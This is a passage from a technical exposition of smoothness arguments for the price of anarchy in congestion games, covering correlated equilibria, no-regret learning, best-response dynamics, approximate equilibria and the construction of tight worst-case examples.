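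3. The final estimate holds for every outcome $s$, whether or not it is an equilibrium. A proof about pure equilibria alone could use more no-deviation inequalities at this step and might reach a smaller number, but the result would then apply only to pure equilibria. The estimate does not have to hold for every $s^*$. One optimum is enough, and Anagnostides and Sandholm, in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, define smoothness in this weaker way.

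4. The coefficient $\mu$ is below 1. Otherwise we cannot subtract $\mu\,C(s)$ and keep a positive multiple of $C(s)$ on the left. Take the two jobs that sit on the wrong machines, where each has a cost of $\ell$ and would have a cost of $\ell + 1$ after moving alone. Their optimal costs are 1 each. The hybrid costs add up to $2\ell + 2$, which is exactly $C(s^*) + C(s)$, so $\lambda = \mu = 1$ fits this pair of outcomes for every $\ell$. The conclusion, $C(s) \le C(s^*) + C(s)$, is true of any outcome, while the real ratio is $\ell$.

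The second premise also allows a fixed mixture of deviations. The averaging argument for symmetric games uses such a mixture, since each player considers all $k$ strategies in the optimum, so its bound also extends to the other forms of play below.

Smoothness bounds apply even to games with no pure equilibrium. Some weighted congestion games have none, yet researchers had found good bounds for the pure equilibria of the whole class. Roughgarden explains that all the known bounds came from smoothness arguments, so they also apply to broader kinds of equilibrium, which every finite game has.

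### Equilibria with random and correlated choices

In a mixed equilibrium the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player its strategy in that outcome. No player can lower its expected cost by disobeying, given the recommendation it received.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less. A player who wants to deviate must commit to one fixed strategy before hearing any recommendation, and no player gains in expectation by doing so. If the distribution is $\sigma$, then for every player $i$ and every strategy $s'_i$,

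$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s)] \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}[C_i(s'_i, s_{-i})].$$

Every pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium, every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden uses one game to show that the four notions differ. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a resource used by $x$ players costs each of them $x$.

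| Equilibrium | How the players choose | Expected cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Four different resources | 1 |
| Mixed | Each player picks one of the six at random | 3/2 |
| Correlated | The mediator picks at random among outcomes with two players on one resource and one player on each of two others | 3/2 |
| Coarse correlated | As in the row above, but the three resources in use are always 0, 2 and 4 or always 1, 3 and 5 | 3/2 |

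In the mixed equilibrium, each of the other three players uses any given resource with probability 1/6, so every resource has an expected cost of $1 + \tfrac36$.

In the correlated equilibrium, a player shares its resource half of the time, so its expected cost is again 3/2. If it disobeyed and moved to another resource, its expected cost would also be 3/2. The other five resources have two players in total if it had been sharing and three if it had been alone, so the resource it joins has, on average, half a player already on it.

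In the last row, suppose a player committed to resource 0. Half of the time, the three other players would be spread over the three even-numbered resources, with an average of one on resource 0, so the committed player's average cost would be 2. The rest of the time, resource 0 would otherwise be empty and the cost would be 1. The overall average is 3/2, so committing gains nothing. But a player who is told to use resource 0 knows that resource 1 is empty and could lower its cost to 1 by moving there, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

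### The extension theorem

Let $\sigma$ be any coarse correlated equilibrium of a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game. The three-line proof still works if we take expectations:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[C(s)] &= \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(s)] \\ &\le \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})] \\ &\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C(s)]. \end{aligned}$$

The second line is the equilibrium condition with $s^*_i$ as the fixed strategy. The third follows from applying smoothness to each outcome that $\sigma$ can produce and averaging. The expected cost is therefore at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum, the same bound as for pure equilibria.

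The four-player game shows why the deviation must not depend on the outcome. If a player in its coarse correlated equilibrium could always move to the next resource, that player's cost would be 1, below the equilibrium cost of 3/2, so the second line would be false for this deviation. The third line needs an estimate for every outcome because none of the outcomes in that distribution is a Nash equilibrium, since each has two players sharing a resource while other resources are empty.

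For affine congestion games, the theorem gives a bound of 5/2 for all four kinds of equilibrium. In the four-player game, the expected total cost is 6 and the optimum costs 4, so the ratio is 3/2. This exceeds 4/3, the worst ratio for pure equilibria when every player may use any one resource, so no smoothness argument can prove the 4/3 bound.

### Players who learn from experience

Coarse correlated equilibria matter because players can reach them by simple learning. Suppose the same game is played $T$ times, with outcomes $s^1, \dots, s^T$. A player's average regret is the difference between its average cost and the average cost of the best single strategy in hindsight, with the other players' choices left as they were:

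$$R_i = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T C_i(s^t) - \min_{s'_i}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T C_i(s'_i, s^t_{-i}).$$

Play is called no-regret if every $R_i$ tends to zero, or below it, as $T$ grows.

To bound the cost of such play, let $\delta_i(s) = C_i(s) - C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})$ be what player $i$ would save in outcome $s$ by switching alone to its optimal strategy. Smoothness gives, for every outcome,

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i \delta_i(s).$$

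At an equilibrium no $\delta_i$ is positive. In a single round of learning some may be large, but player $i$'s average saving over all rounds is at most $R_i$, because $s^*_i$ is one of the fixed strategies in the definition of regret. Averaging over the rounds therefore gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i.$$

As the regrets vanish, the average cost falls to at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues had already proved the 5/2 bound for no-regret play in affine congestion games in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). Roughgarden's theorem extends such results to every smooth game.

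Not every sensible-looking rule has vanishing regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) discusses "follow the leader", the rule of always choosing whatever would have been best so far. If ten players follow this rule on ten links, each costing $x$ at load $x$, and break ties in the same order, they all start on link 1. That link then has the worst record, so they all move to link 2, then link 3, and so on in a cycle. Each player has a cost of 10 in every round, and the total of 100 is ten times the optimum. A player who had stayed on one link would have shared it with the others only once in ten rounds, for an average cost of 1.9. Each player's average regret is therefore 8.1 per round, and it doesn't shrink over time.

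Hartline proves that every deterministic rule has this weakness against some sequence of payoffs, so a learner has to randomise. The exponential weights method chooses each strategy with a probability that grows exponentially with its past performance. With $N$ strategies and payoffs between 0 and $h$, the method's expected average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, whatever the other players do.

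If the ten players on ten links all used this method, the bound on their expected average total cost would be $25 + 455/\sqrt T$. The 25 is 5/2 times the optimum, and the error term is about 4.6 after 10,000 rounds and 0.5 after a million. Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) show in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* that the error in total welfare shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, when all players use methods that give extra weight to recent rounds.

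The bound holds even if the players never settle down. In the four-player game, they could cycle forever through the outcomes of the coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player would have zero regret, although in every round two players share a resource and either could gain by leaving. The bound applies to the average over rounds, and a single round can be much worse. Blum and colleagues found that when the social cost is the makespan, which is not a sum, no-regret play on $n$ identical links can lead to a social cost at least of order $\sqrt n$ times the optimum.

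The extension theorem assumes so little that it covers even no-regret learners whose play converges to outcomes made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues construct such learners. They also show that learners who take large steps can do much worse than the bound. With negligibly small players and costs of degree $p$, the average cost of such play can be $2^p$ times the optimum, while the worst ratio at equilibrium grows only like $p/\ln p$. A factor of this size arises if all the traffic jumps back and forth between two identical links of cost $x^p$. With one unit of traffic, each driver has a cost of 1, compared with $2^{-p}$ if the traffic split evenly. This does not contradict the theorem, because the jumping drivers' regret does not vanish. A driver who stayed on one link would find it empty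 every second round and have an average cost of 1/2.

Under stronger conditions, learning leads to approximate Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and Sandholm study sequences of games with more and more players, in which the share of the optimal welfare that smoothness guarantees approaches 100 per cent. If it does so fast enough, optimistic gradient descent, a no-regret method, reaches states in which almost all players are almost best responding.

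### An optimum with twice as many players

Smoothness also allows a comparison with an optimum that has to serve more players. Let $s$ be an equilibrium of an affine congestion game, and let $\hat s$ be an optimum of the game in which every player has $\ell$ copies. In the original game, player $i$ could switch to the strategy of any of its $\ell$ copies, which gives $\ell$ no-deviation inequalities per player. Adding them all up gives

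$$\ell\, C(s) \le \tfrac53\, C(\hat s) + \tfrac13\, C(s).$$

The integer lemma still applies when the two outcomes have different numbers of players, because it involves only the number of users of each resource in each outcome. With $\ell = 2$, the inequality becomes $\tfrac53 C(s) \le \tfrac53 C(\hat s)$, so an equilibrium never costs more than an optimum with two copies of every player. Combining the 5/2 bound with the fact that doubling the players at least doubles the optimal cost gives only $C(s) \le \tfrac54 C(\hat s)$.

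In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, the equilibrium costs 7.5. With six players, the best outcome puts two users on each of the six resources and costs 12.

For a general class of games, the argument requires a slightly stronger form of smoothness that allows for the copies, and duplicating or deleting players must always produce another game in the class. Congestion games meet both conditions for any set of allowed cost functions. The comparison also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret play.

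### Best-response sequences

Players may also move one at a time, each switching to its lowest-cost strategy given the others' current choices. Reaching a pure equilibrium of a congestion game this way can take exponentially many moves, but Roughgarden shows that costs can come close to the smoothness bound much earlier.

His result requires a potential function $\Phi$ that is positive, never exceeds the total cost, and changes by exactly the mover's change in cost. Rosenthal's potential has these properties when costs are positive and do not fall as load increases. The result also depends on the order of moves. In the simplest version, the player who can save the most always moves next.

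Choose a small $\varepsilon > 0$ and call an outcome bad if the savings $\delta_i(s)$ add up to at least $\varepsilon(1-\mu)\,C(s)$. By the inequality for a single outcome, every outcome that is not bad satisfies

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{(1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)}\,C(s^*).$$

In a bad outcome, at least one of the $k$ players can save $\varepsilon(1-\mu)\,C(s)/k$ or more. The next move therefore lowers the potential by at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\mu)/k$. The potential never rises and cannot fall below its minimum $\Phi_{\min}$, so if play starts at $s^0$, the number of bad outcomes is at most of order

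$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\mu)}\,\ln\frac{\Phi(s^0)}{\Phi_{\min}}.$$

Suppose an affine congestion game has 100 players and the starting potential is 1,000 times the minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all but about 10,400 outcomes in the sequence cost at most 2.78 times the optimum, however long the sequence is. The outcomes that exceed this bound need not all come first, because a move that helps one player can raise the total cost. But with affine costs, the total cost is at most twice the potential, so after the first outcome that meets the bound, no later outcome can cost more than twice as much as that one.

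The result also holds with high probability if the next mover is chosen at random, though with somewhat more bad outcomes. If the order is arbitrary, best responses can take exponentially many moves to reach an outcome with any useful guarantee, even with affine costs. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, by Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, gives a different restriction that works. Players may move in any order, as long as each regularly gets a turn and moves only if this lowers its cost by more than a fixed percentage. If one more user can multiply a resource's cost by at most a constant, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to the price of anarchy in polynomially many moves.

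Similar results hold when players maximise payoffs. Suppose each player covers one item, the social value is the total value of the covered items, and a player's payoff is the value that would be lost without that player. If each player switched alone to its item in the optimum, the payoffs from these separate switches would add up to at least the value of the items that the optimum covers and the current outcome does not, which is at least the optimal value minus the current value. At an equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so the current payoffs add up to at least this difference. They also add up to at most the current value, so every equilibrium has at least half of the optimal value.

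The social value is itself a potential here, so best responses converge. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, simulated best responses on 18,000 random problems with two to six players and two to nine items. No equilibrium had less than 51.5 per cent of the optimal value. The worst result over all orders of play averaged 96 per cent of the optimal value, or 93 per cent in the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in value. Because the problems were small and random, these results do not show how often bad equilibria occur in larger or structured problems.

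Without a potential function, best responses can lead to outcomes far worse than any equilibrium. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) describes a game with $n$ players in which each has one responsible strategy and $n$ irresponsible ones. Every responsible player adds to the social value, but the irresponsible players together add no more than a single irresponsible player would. A responsible player always receives at least 1. Everyone's choices together determine which player receives a bonus, and each player always has an irresponsible strategy that would win it. The best response is therefore always irresponsible, so the social value ends up a factor of $n$ below the optimum and stays there.

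Yet the price of anarchy of this game is close to 1, because at a Nash equilibrium each player must expect a payoff of at least 1, which it could get by acting responsibly. Blum and colleagues point out that the average payoffs of the best-responding players tend to zero as $n$ grows, although each could have had 1 in every round. These players have large regret, so the extension theorem does not cover their play.

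## Near-equilibria and equilibria that players strictly prefer

Real players may accept a choice slightly worse than the best one available, in which case the no-deviation inequalities fail by a small amount. If players instead strictly prefer their equilibrium strategies, the inequalities hold with slack. The smoothness proof covers both cases, giving a larger bound in the first and a smaller one in the second.

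### Players who tolerate a small loss

For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, an outcome $s$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ by switching alone:

$$C_i(s) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}).$$

Drivers may not notice that another route would save them a minute on an hour-long trip. Near-equilibria can also be easier to compute than exact ones. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for affine costs that finds near-equilibria with a tolerance arbitrarily close to 0.61.

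In the smoothness proof, the tolerance multiplies the sum of the hybrid costs:

$$\begin{aligned} C(s) &\le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \\ &\le (1+\varepsilon)\lambda\, C(s^*) + (1+\varepsilon)\mu\, C(s). \end{aligned}$$

If $(1+\varepsilon)\mu < 1$, we can subtract the last term and get

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1-(1+\varepsilon)\mu}.$$

Roughgarden shows that the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria with the same tolerance. For affine costs, $\lambda = \tfrac53$ and $\mu = \tfrac13$ give

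$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{5(1+\varepsilon)}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

A tolerance of 10 per cent raises the bound from 2.5 to 2.89, or by 16 per cent. The increase exceeds 10 per cent because the tolerance also increases the coefficient of $C(s)$ on the right-hand side of the inequality.

At $\varepsilon = 2$ that share reaches 1. The inequality becomes $C(s) \le 5\,C(s^*) + C(s)$, which is true of any outcome. The real worst ratio is still finite, and a different choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ gives its value. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, extend the integer lemma to a whole family. For every whole number $t \ge 1$ and all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$,

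$$y(z+1) \le \frac{t^2+3t+1}{2t+1}\,y^2 + \frac{1}{2t+1}\,z^2.$$

The case $t=1$ is the original lemma. For $y = 1$, the right side minus the left is $(z-t)(z-t-1)/(2t+1)$, which is never negative for a whole number $z$. A larger $t$ gives a smaller $\mu$, which leaves room for more tolerance, but also a larger $\lambda$. The best choice therefore depends on $\varepsilon$:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Bound for affine costs |
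|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ |
| 1/3 to 5/4 | 11/5 | 1/5 | $11(1+\varepsilon)/(4-\varepsilon)$ |
| 5/4 to 11/5 | 19/7 | 1/7 | $19(1+\varepsilon)/(6-\varepsilon)$ |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the original constants bound the total cost by 10 times the optimum, and the second row lowers this bound to 7.33. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the third row gives a bound of 14.25. For the outcomes that Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi's algorithm finds, the second row gives a total cost of at most about 5.2 times the optimum.

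Christodoulou and colleagues also construct games that reach these bounds for every $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ up to $\tfrac13$, their game is a variant of the three-player example, in which all players are indifferent at the bad equilibrium. Each $v$ resource costs $x$ at load $x$, and each $u$ resource costs $\gamma x$. If everyone uses the long strategy, each player has a cost of $4+\gamma$, and a player who alone switched to the short strategy would have a cost of $3+2\gamma$. If everyone uses the short strategy, each has a cost of $1+\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the original game with all costs doubled. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$ the three costs are 4.5, 4 and 1.5, so players who tolerate a cost 12.5 per cent higher than they would have by switching may stay at an outcome that costs three times the optimum.

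Tolerance also makes some better outcomes stable. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the best $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of an affine congestion game costs at most $(1+\sqrt3)/(\varepsilon+\sqrt3)$ times the optimum, a bound that falls from 1.58 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 1 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The optimum is always a 1-equilibrium. A player who leaves a resource lowers the total cost by at least the player's own cost there, and one who joins a resource raises the total by at most twice the player's new cost there. A move that cut a player's cost by more than half would therefore lower the total cost, which is impossible at the optimum.

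### How far tolerance can move the cost of traffic

When players are negligibly small, the same argument starts from the variational inequality with an extra factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With affine costs and $\varepsilon \le 1$, it shows that the cost of a near-equilibrium is at most $4(1+\varepsilon)/(3-\varepsilon)$ times the optimum. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this bound tends to 4/3, the ordinary price of anarchy. The bound does not show how much the tolerance itself changes the cost.

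Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, therefore compare near-equilibria with the exact equilibria, which all have the same total cost, rather than with the optimum. In their model, every driver uses a route that costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as much as the cheapest one available under the current traffic.

Let $f$ be an exact equilibrium and $g$ an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The variational inequality for $f$ and its relaxed form for $g$ are

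$$\sum_e f_e\,c_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\,c_e(f_e), \qquad \sum_e g_e\,c_e(g_e) \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_e f_e\,c_e(g_e).$$

Adding them and rearranging gives

$$\sum_e (g_e - f_e)\big(c_e(g_e) - c_e(f_e)\big) \le \varepsilon \sum_e f_e\,c_e(g_e).$$

With affine costs, the left side is $\sum_e a_e (g_e - f_e)^2$. The squares of the load differences are therefore of order $\varepsilon$, so the differences themselves, and the change in total cost, can be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For polynomial costs of degree $d$, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total cost can rise or fall by a fraction of about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, however many resources there are. They also give the exact limits for every $\varepsilon$. For affine costs, the upper limits on the ratio of the near-equilibrium cost to the equilibrium cost are

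| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio to the exact equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | $1/\big(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}\big)$ |
| 1/3 to 1 | $4(1+\varepsilon)/(3-\varepsilon)$ |
| 1 and above | $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ |

The lower limit is $1-\rho+\rho^2$ with $\rho = \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4\varepsilon}-\varepsilon\big)$ for $\varepsilon \le \tfrac12$, and 3/4 for larger $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of 1 per cent can thus raise the total cost by up to 11 per cent or lower it by up to 8.6 per cent.

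Even such a small tolerance can lower the total cost, for example in ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. At the exact equilibrium, all traffic takes the link that costs $x$ in every copy, so each driver's cost is 10. Suppose instead that each driver takes the constant link in one copy, with a tenth of the drivers doing so in each copy. The other links then cost 0.9, and each driver's cost is $9 \cdot 0.9 + 1 = 9.1$. The cheapest route costs 9, so every driver is within about 1 per cent of the best choice, while the total cost is 9 per cent below the equilibrium cost. A navigation app could use drivers' tolerance to assign routes like these.

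Tolerating small losses can do as much harm. In one of Cheng and Jiang's games, there are 19 groups of drivers, each with one unit of traffic, and 19 shared resources in a circle, each with cost $x$ at load $x$. Each group can use ten consecutive shared resources, or the other nine and a private resource with a constant cost of 9. If all groups choose the second option, every shared resource has a load of 9 and both options cost 90, so this is an exact equilibrium. If all groups choose the first, the loads are 10 and each driver has a cost of 100, while switching would give a cost of 99. Drivers who tolerate a loss of just over 1 per cent may therefore keep the first option, although the total cost is 11 per cent higher than in the exact equilibrium.

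Takalloo and Kwon earlier obtained the bound $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$ for small tolerances, under an extra condition on the game. The bound does not hold in general without that condition, because the increase in the example with 19 groups exceeds the 2 per cent that the formula allows. For degree 4 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the formula allows an increase of 5 per cent, but the largest possible increase is about 24 per cent. The formula is exact without the extra condition when $\varepsilon$ is at least 1 for affine costs, or at least about 0.5 for degree 4.

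The effect of tolerance also depends on the network's layout. A series-parallel network is one built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Kleer and Schäfer showed that if such a network has a single origin and destination, tolerance can raise the total cost by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. Cheng and Jiang prove that tolerance can lower the cost on these networks by at most about $h\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the largest number of links on a route. On networks like the one in Braess's paradox, tolerance can raise or lower the cost by order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, even if no route has more than three links.

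### Players who strictly prefer the equilibrium

Now suppose the players would lose by switching to their strategies in the optimum. The stability margin $S$ adds up these losses and divides them by the equilibrium cost:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i \big[C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - C_i(s)\big]}{C(s)}.$$

No term in the sum is negative at an equilibrium, and $S = 0$ only if every player is indifferent. By this definition the hybrid costs add up to exactly $(1+S)\,C(s)$, so smoothness gives

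$$(1+S)\,C(s) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s), \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1+S-\mu}.$$

For affine costs this bound is $5/(2+3S)$. If switching would raise the players' costs by 20 per cent in total, the equilibrium costs at most 1.92 times the optimum. If switching would double their costs in total, the equilibrium is optimal.

Interest in this effect began with games where each player chooses one item to cover. In *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, Seaton and Brown (2021) suggested that algorithms could exploit the fragility of the worst case to make up for communication failures. They later proved the bound for smooth games.

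*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown) replaces the formula with a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Only each player's strategies at the equilibrium and in the optimum matter, so a player uses a given resource at the equilibrium only, in the optimum only, in both or in neither. For each pattern of use across all the players and each type of cost function, the program has a variable that measures the total weight of the resources that fit. It sets the equilibrium cost to 1, imposes every player's no-deviation inequality and a total margin of at least $S$, and minimises the cost of the other outcome. If the minimum is $p$, the ratio is at most $1/p$. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of players, and eight players with cubic costs already require more than 260,000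 variables.

The program also works when players pay tolls that do not count towards the social cost. For cubic costs, Hill and colleagues computed the bound without tolls and with three kinds of toll. The bound fell strictly as $S$ rose from 0 to 1 in all four cases.

They found numerically that, without tolls, the program gives a bound strictly smaller than $\lambda/(1+S-\mu)$ for some values of $S$. This is partly because the best $\lambda$ and $\mu$ depend on the margin, just as they depend on the tolerance. For quadratic costs, the constants $\tfrac{115}{19}$ and $\tfrac{7}{19}$ give the best bound at $S = 0$, about 9.58. Once $S$ exceeds 1/8, the constants $\tfrac{23}{7}$ and $\tfrac57$ give a smaller bound, and at $S = \tfrac12$ they reduce it from 5.35 to 4.18.

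For affine costs, the simple formula is already exact for $S$ between 0 and 1. The variant of the three-player game reaches it if we raise $\gamma$ above 1:

| $\gamma$ | Cost at the equilibrium | Cost after switching alone | Cost in the optimum | $S$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 0.5 | 1.43 |

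Hill and colleagues also report an improvement for affine costs, but with three or more players no valid bound can be lower than $5/(2+3S)$ in this range.

They also prove that if a game attains the worst ratio of its class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium strategy and its strategy in the optimum. For affine costs this follows from the formula, since a ratio of 5/2 requires $S = 0$. The theorem also covers classes with other costs, a fixed number of players or tolls. Its proof shows that each player's no-deviation inequality has a positive weight in the dual of the linear program, so the inequality must hold with equality in a worst-case game.

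### How likely bad equilibria are

Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare, and that players may avoid them by randomising among their strategies of equal cost. This is plausible for equilibria that reach the worst ratio exactly, because they require every player to have tied strategies, and a small change in the costs can break a tie.

But an equilibrium can be almost as bad without ties. With $\gamma = 1.1$, every player strictly prefers the equilibrium by about 2 per cent, and its cost is still 2.43 times the optimum. Because the preferences are strict, it remains an equilibrium after any sufficiently small change in the costs. The theorem therefore rules out a ratio of exactly 2.5 without ties, but not one slightly below it. To estimate how often such equilibria occur, we would need to know which games arise in practice and how players reach an outcome.

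Piliouras and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria that make the congestion-game bounds tight are unstable under natural learning dynamics, which converge to them only from a measure-zero set of starting points. But strict pure equilibria attract learners who start close enough to them. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.1 therefore makes the bad equilibrium stable and barely lowers its cost relative to the optimum.

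How close is close enough depends on the margin. Suppose that in the three-player game each of the other two players uses its short strategy with probability $p$. The remaining player then prefers its long strategy only if

$$p < \frac{\gamma - 1}{2(\gamma+1)}.$$

For $\gamma = 1.1$ this is 2.4 per cent, so a little experimentation by the others is enough to make the player leave. For $\gamma = 2$ it is 17 per cent, and the ratio at the equilibrium is 2. In this game, players leave worse equilibria more easily.

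Players who are indifferent at an equilibrium may still have no other equilibrium to move to. In Pigou's network, which reaches the worst ratio of 4/3, all drivers are indifferent between the two roads at equilibrium, but that equilibrium is the only one.

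## When the bound equals the true worst case

Roughgarden proved that if we restrict only the cost functions in congestion games, a proof that covers only pure equilibria cannot give a smaller bound than the best smoothness proof. For any set of non-negative, nondecreasing cost functions, the best smoothness bound for all congestion games with costs from that set equals the worst ratio that their pure equilibria reach or approach. Roughgarden calls a class of games with this property tight. In a tight class, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria all have the same worst ratio as pure ones.

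The theorem needs the players' strategies to be unrestricted. For example, affine games in which every player chooses any single resource do not form a tight class, because no smoothness proof can establish their bound of 4/3.

### One condition per resource

Smoothness is a statement about every pair of outcomes in every game of the class. Because the total cost is a sum over resources, it follows from a condition on single resources:

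$$c(x+1)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x.$$

This must hold for every cost function $c$ in the set and all whole numbers $x \ge 0$ and $x^* \ge 1$, which are the resource's loads in the outcomes $s$ and $s^*$. As in the 5/2 proof, the left side is at least the resource's contribution to the sum of the hybrid costs, so summing over all resources gives smoothness. A resource that nobody uses in $s^*$ adds nothing to the left and $\mu\,c(x)\,x$ to the right, so the inequality still holds if $\mu \ge 0$. When costs are positive, the condition rules out a negative $\mu$, because with $x^* = 1$ it implies $\mu \ge (1-\lambda)/x$ for every $x \ge 1$.

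For affine costs, this condition is the integer lemma behind the 5/2 bound. For other costs, we have to find the best $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

### Two lines in a plane

Treat $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as coordinates in a plane. Each choice of $c$, $x$ and $x^*$ gives a condition that is linear in $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so it allows only the points on one side of a line. Roughgarden's example has the cost function $c(x) = x$ and loads of at most 2. With one user in the optimum, the conditions for zero, one and two users at the equilibrium are

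$$\lambda \ge 1, \qquad \lambda + \mu \ge 2, \qquad \lambda + 4\mu \ge 3.$$

The three conditions with $x^* = 2$ follow from these. Among the allowed points with $\mu < 1$, we want the one with the smallest bound $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

| $\mu$ | Smallest allowed $\lambda$ | Condition that sets it | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$ | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$ | 2.75 |
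| 1/3 | 5/3 | both | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ | 4.33 |

The points that give the bound $\rho$ form the line $\lambda + \rho\mu = \rho$, which passes through $(0, 1)$ for every $\rho$. Lowering the bound rotates this line about that point. The line last touches the allowed region at the corner $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$, where $\lambda + \mu = 2$ meets $\lambda + 4\mu = 3$. Larger loads add more lines, but none of them cuts off this corner, by the integer lemma.

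### From two conditions to a bad game

Each of the two conditions that meet at the corner specifies a cost function, a load at the equilibrium and a load in the optimum. Roughgarden builds a game in which every resource matches one of the two conditions. The resources form two cycles, one for each condition, each with one position per player. At the equilibrium, player $i$ uses a run of consecutive resources on each cycle, starting at position $i$. In the optimum, the player uses a run on each cycle that ends just before position $i$. Each run's length equals the load that the condition specifies for that outcome, so by symmetry every resource on the cycle has exactly that load. The cycles are long enough that a player's two strategies never overlap.

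For the cost function $c(x) = x$, this gives the three-player game that reaches 5/2. Quadratic costs show better how the two cycles work together. For $c(x) = x^2$, the corner comes from the conditions for two and three users at the equilibrium and one in the optimum:

$$\lambda + 8\mu \ge 9, \qquad \lambda + 27\mu \ge 16.$$

They meet at $\lambda = \tfrac{115}{19}$ and $\mu = \tfrac{7}{19}$, which gives a bound of $\tfrac{115}{12} \approx 9.58$. The game has four players, four resources $a_0, \dots, a_3$ that cost $11x^2$, and four resources $b_0, \dots, b_3$ that cost $x^2$:

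| Player | Strategy in the optimum | Strategy at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_3, b_3$ | $a_0, a_1, b_0, b_1, b_2$ |
| 1 | $a_0, b_0$ | $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2, b_3$ |
| 2 | $a_1, b_1$ | $a_2, a_3, b_2, b_3, b_0$ |
| 3 | $a_2, b_2$ | $a_3, a_0, b_3, b_0, b_1$ |

At the equilibrium, each $a$ resource has two users and each $b$ resource has three, so every player's cost is $2 \cdot 11 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 9 = 115$. A player who switched alone would be the third user of an $a$ resource and the fourth user of a $b$ resource. Their cost would be $11 \cdot 9 + 16 = 115$, so no player gains by switching. In the optimum, each player's cost is $11 + 1 = 12$.

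The factor of 11 makes the players exactly indifferent between staying and switching. If there were only $a$ resources and they cost $x^2$, staying would cost 8 and switching 9, so the players would strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio would be 8. With only $b$ resources, the ratio would be 27, but staying would cost 27 and switching 16, so the players would switch. Combining the two cycles with weights 11 and 1 gives a ratio equal to the weighted average, $(11 \cdot 8 + 27)/12$. If the class contains only the cost function $x^2$, we can replace each $a$ resource by eleven identical resources that cost $x^2$.

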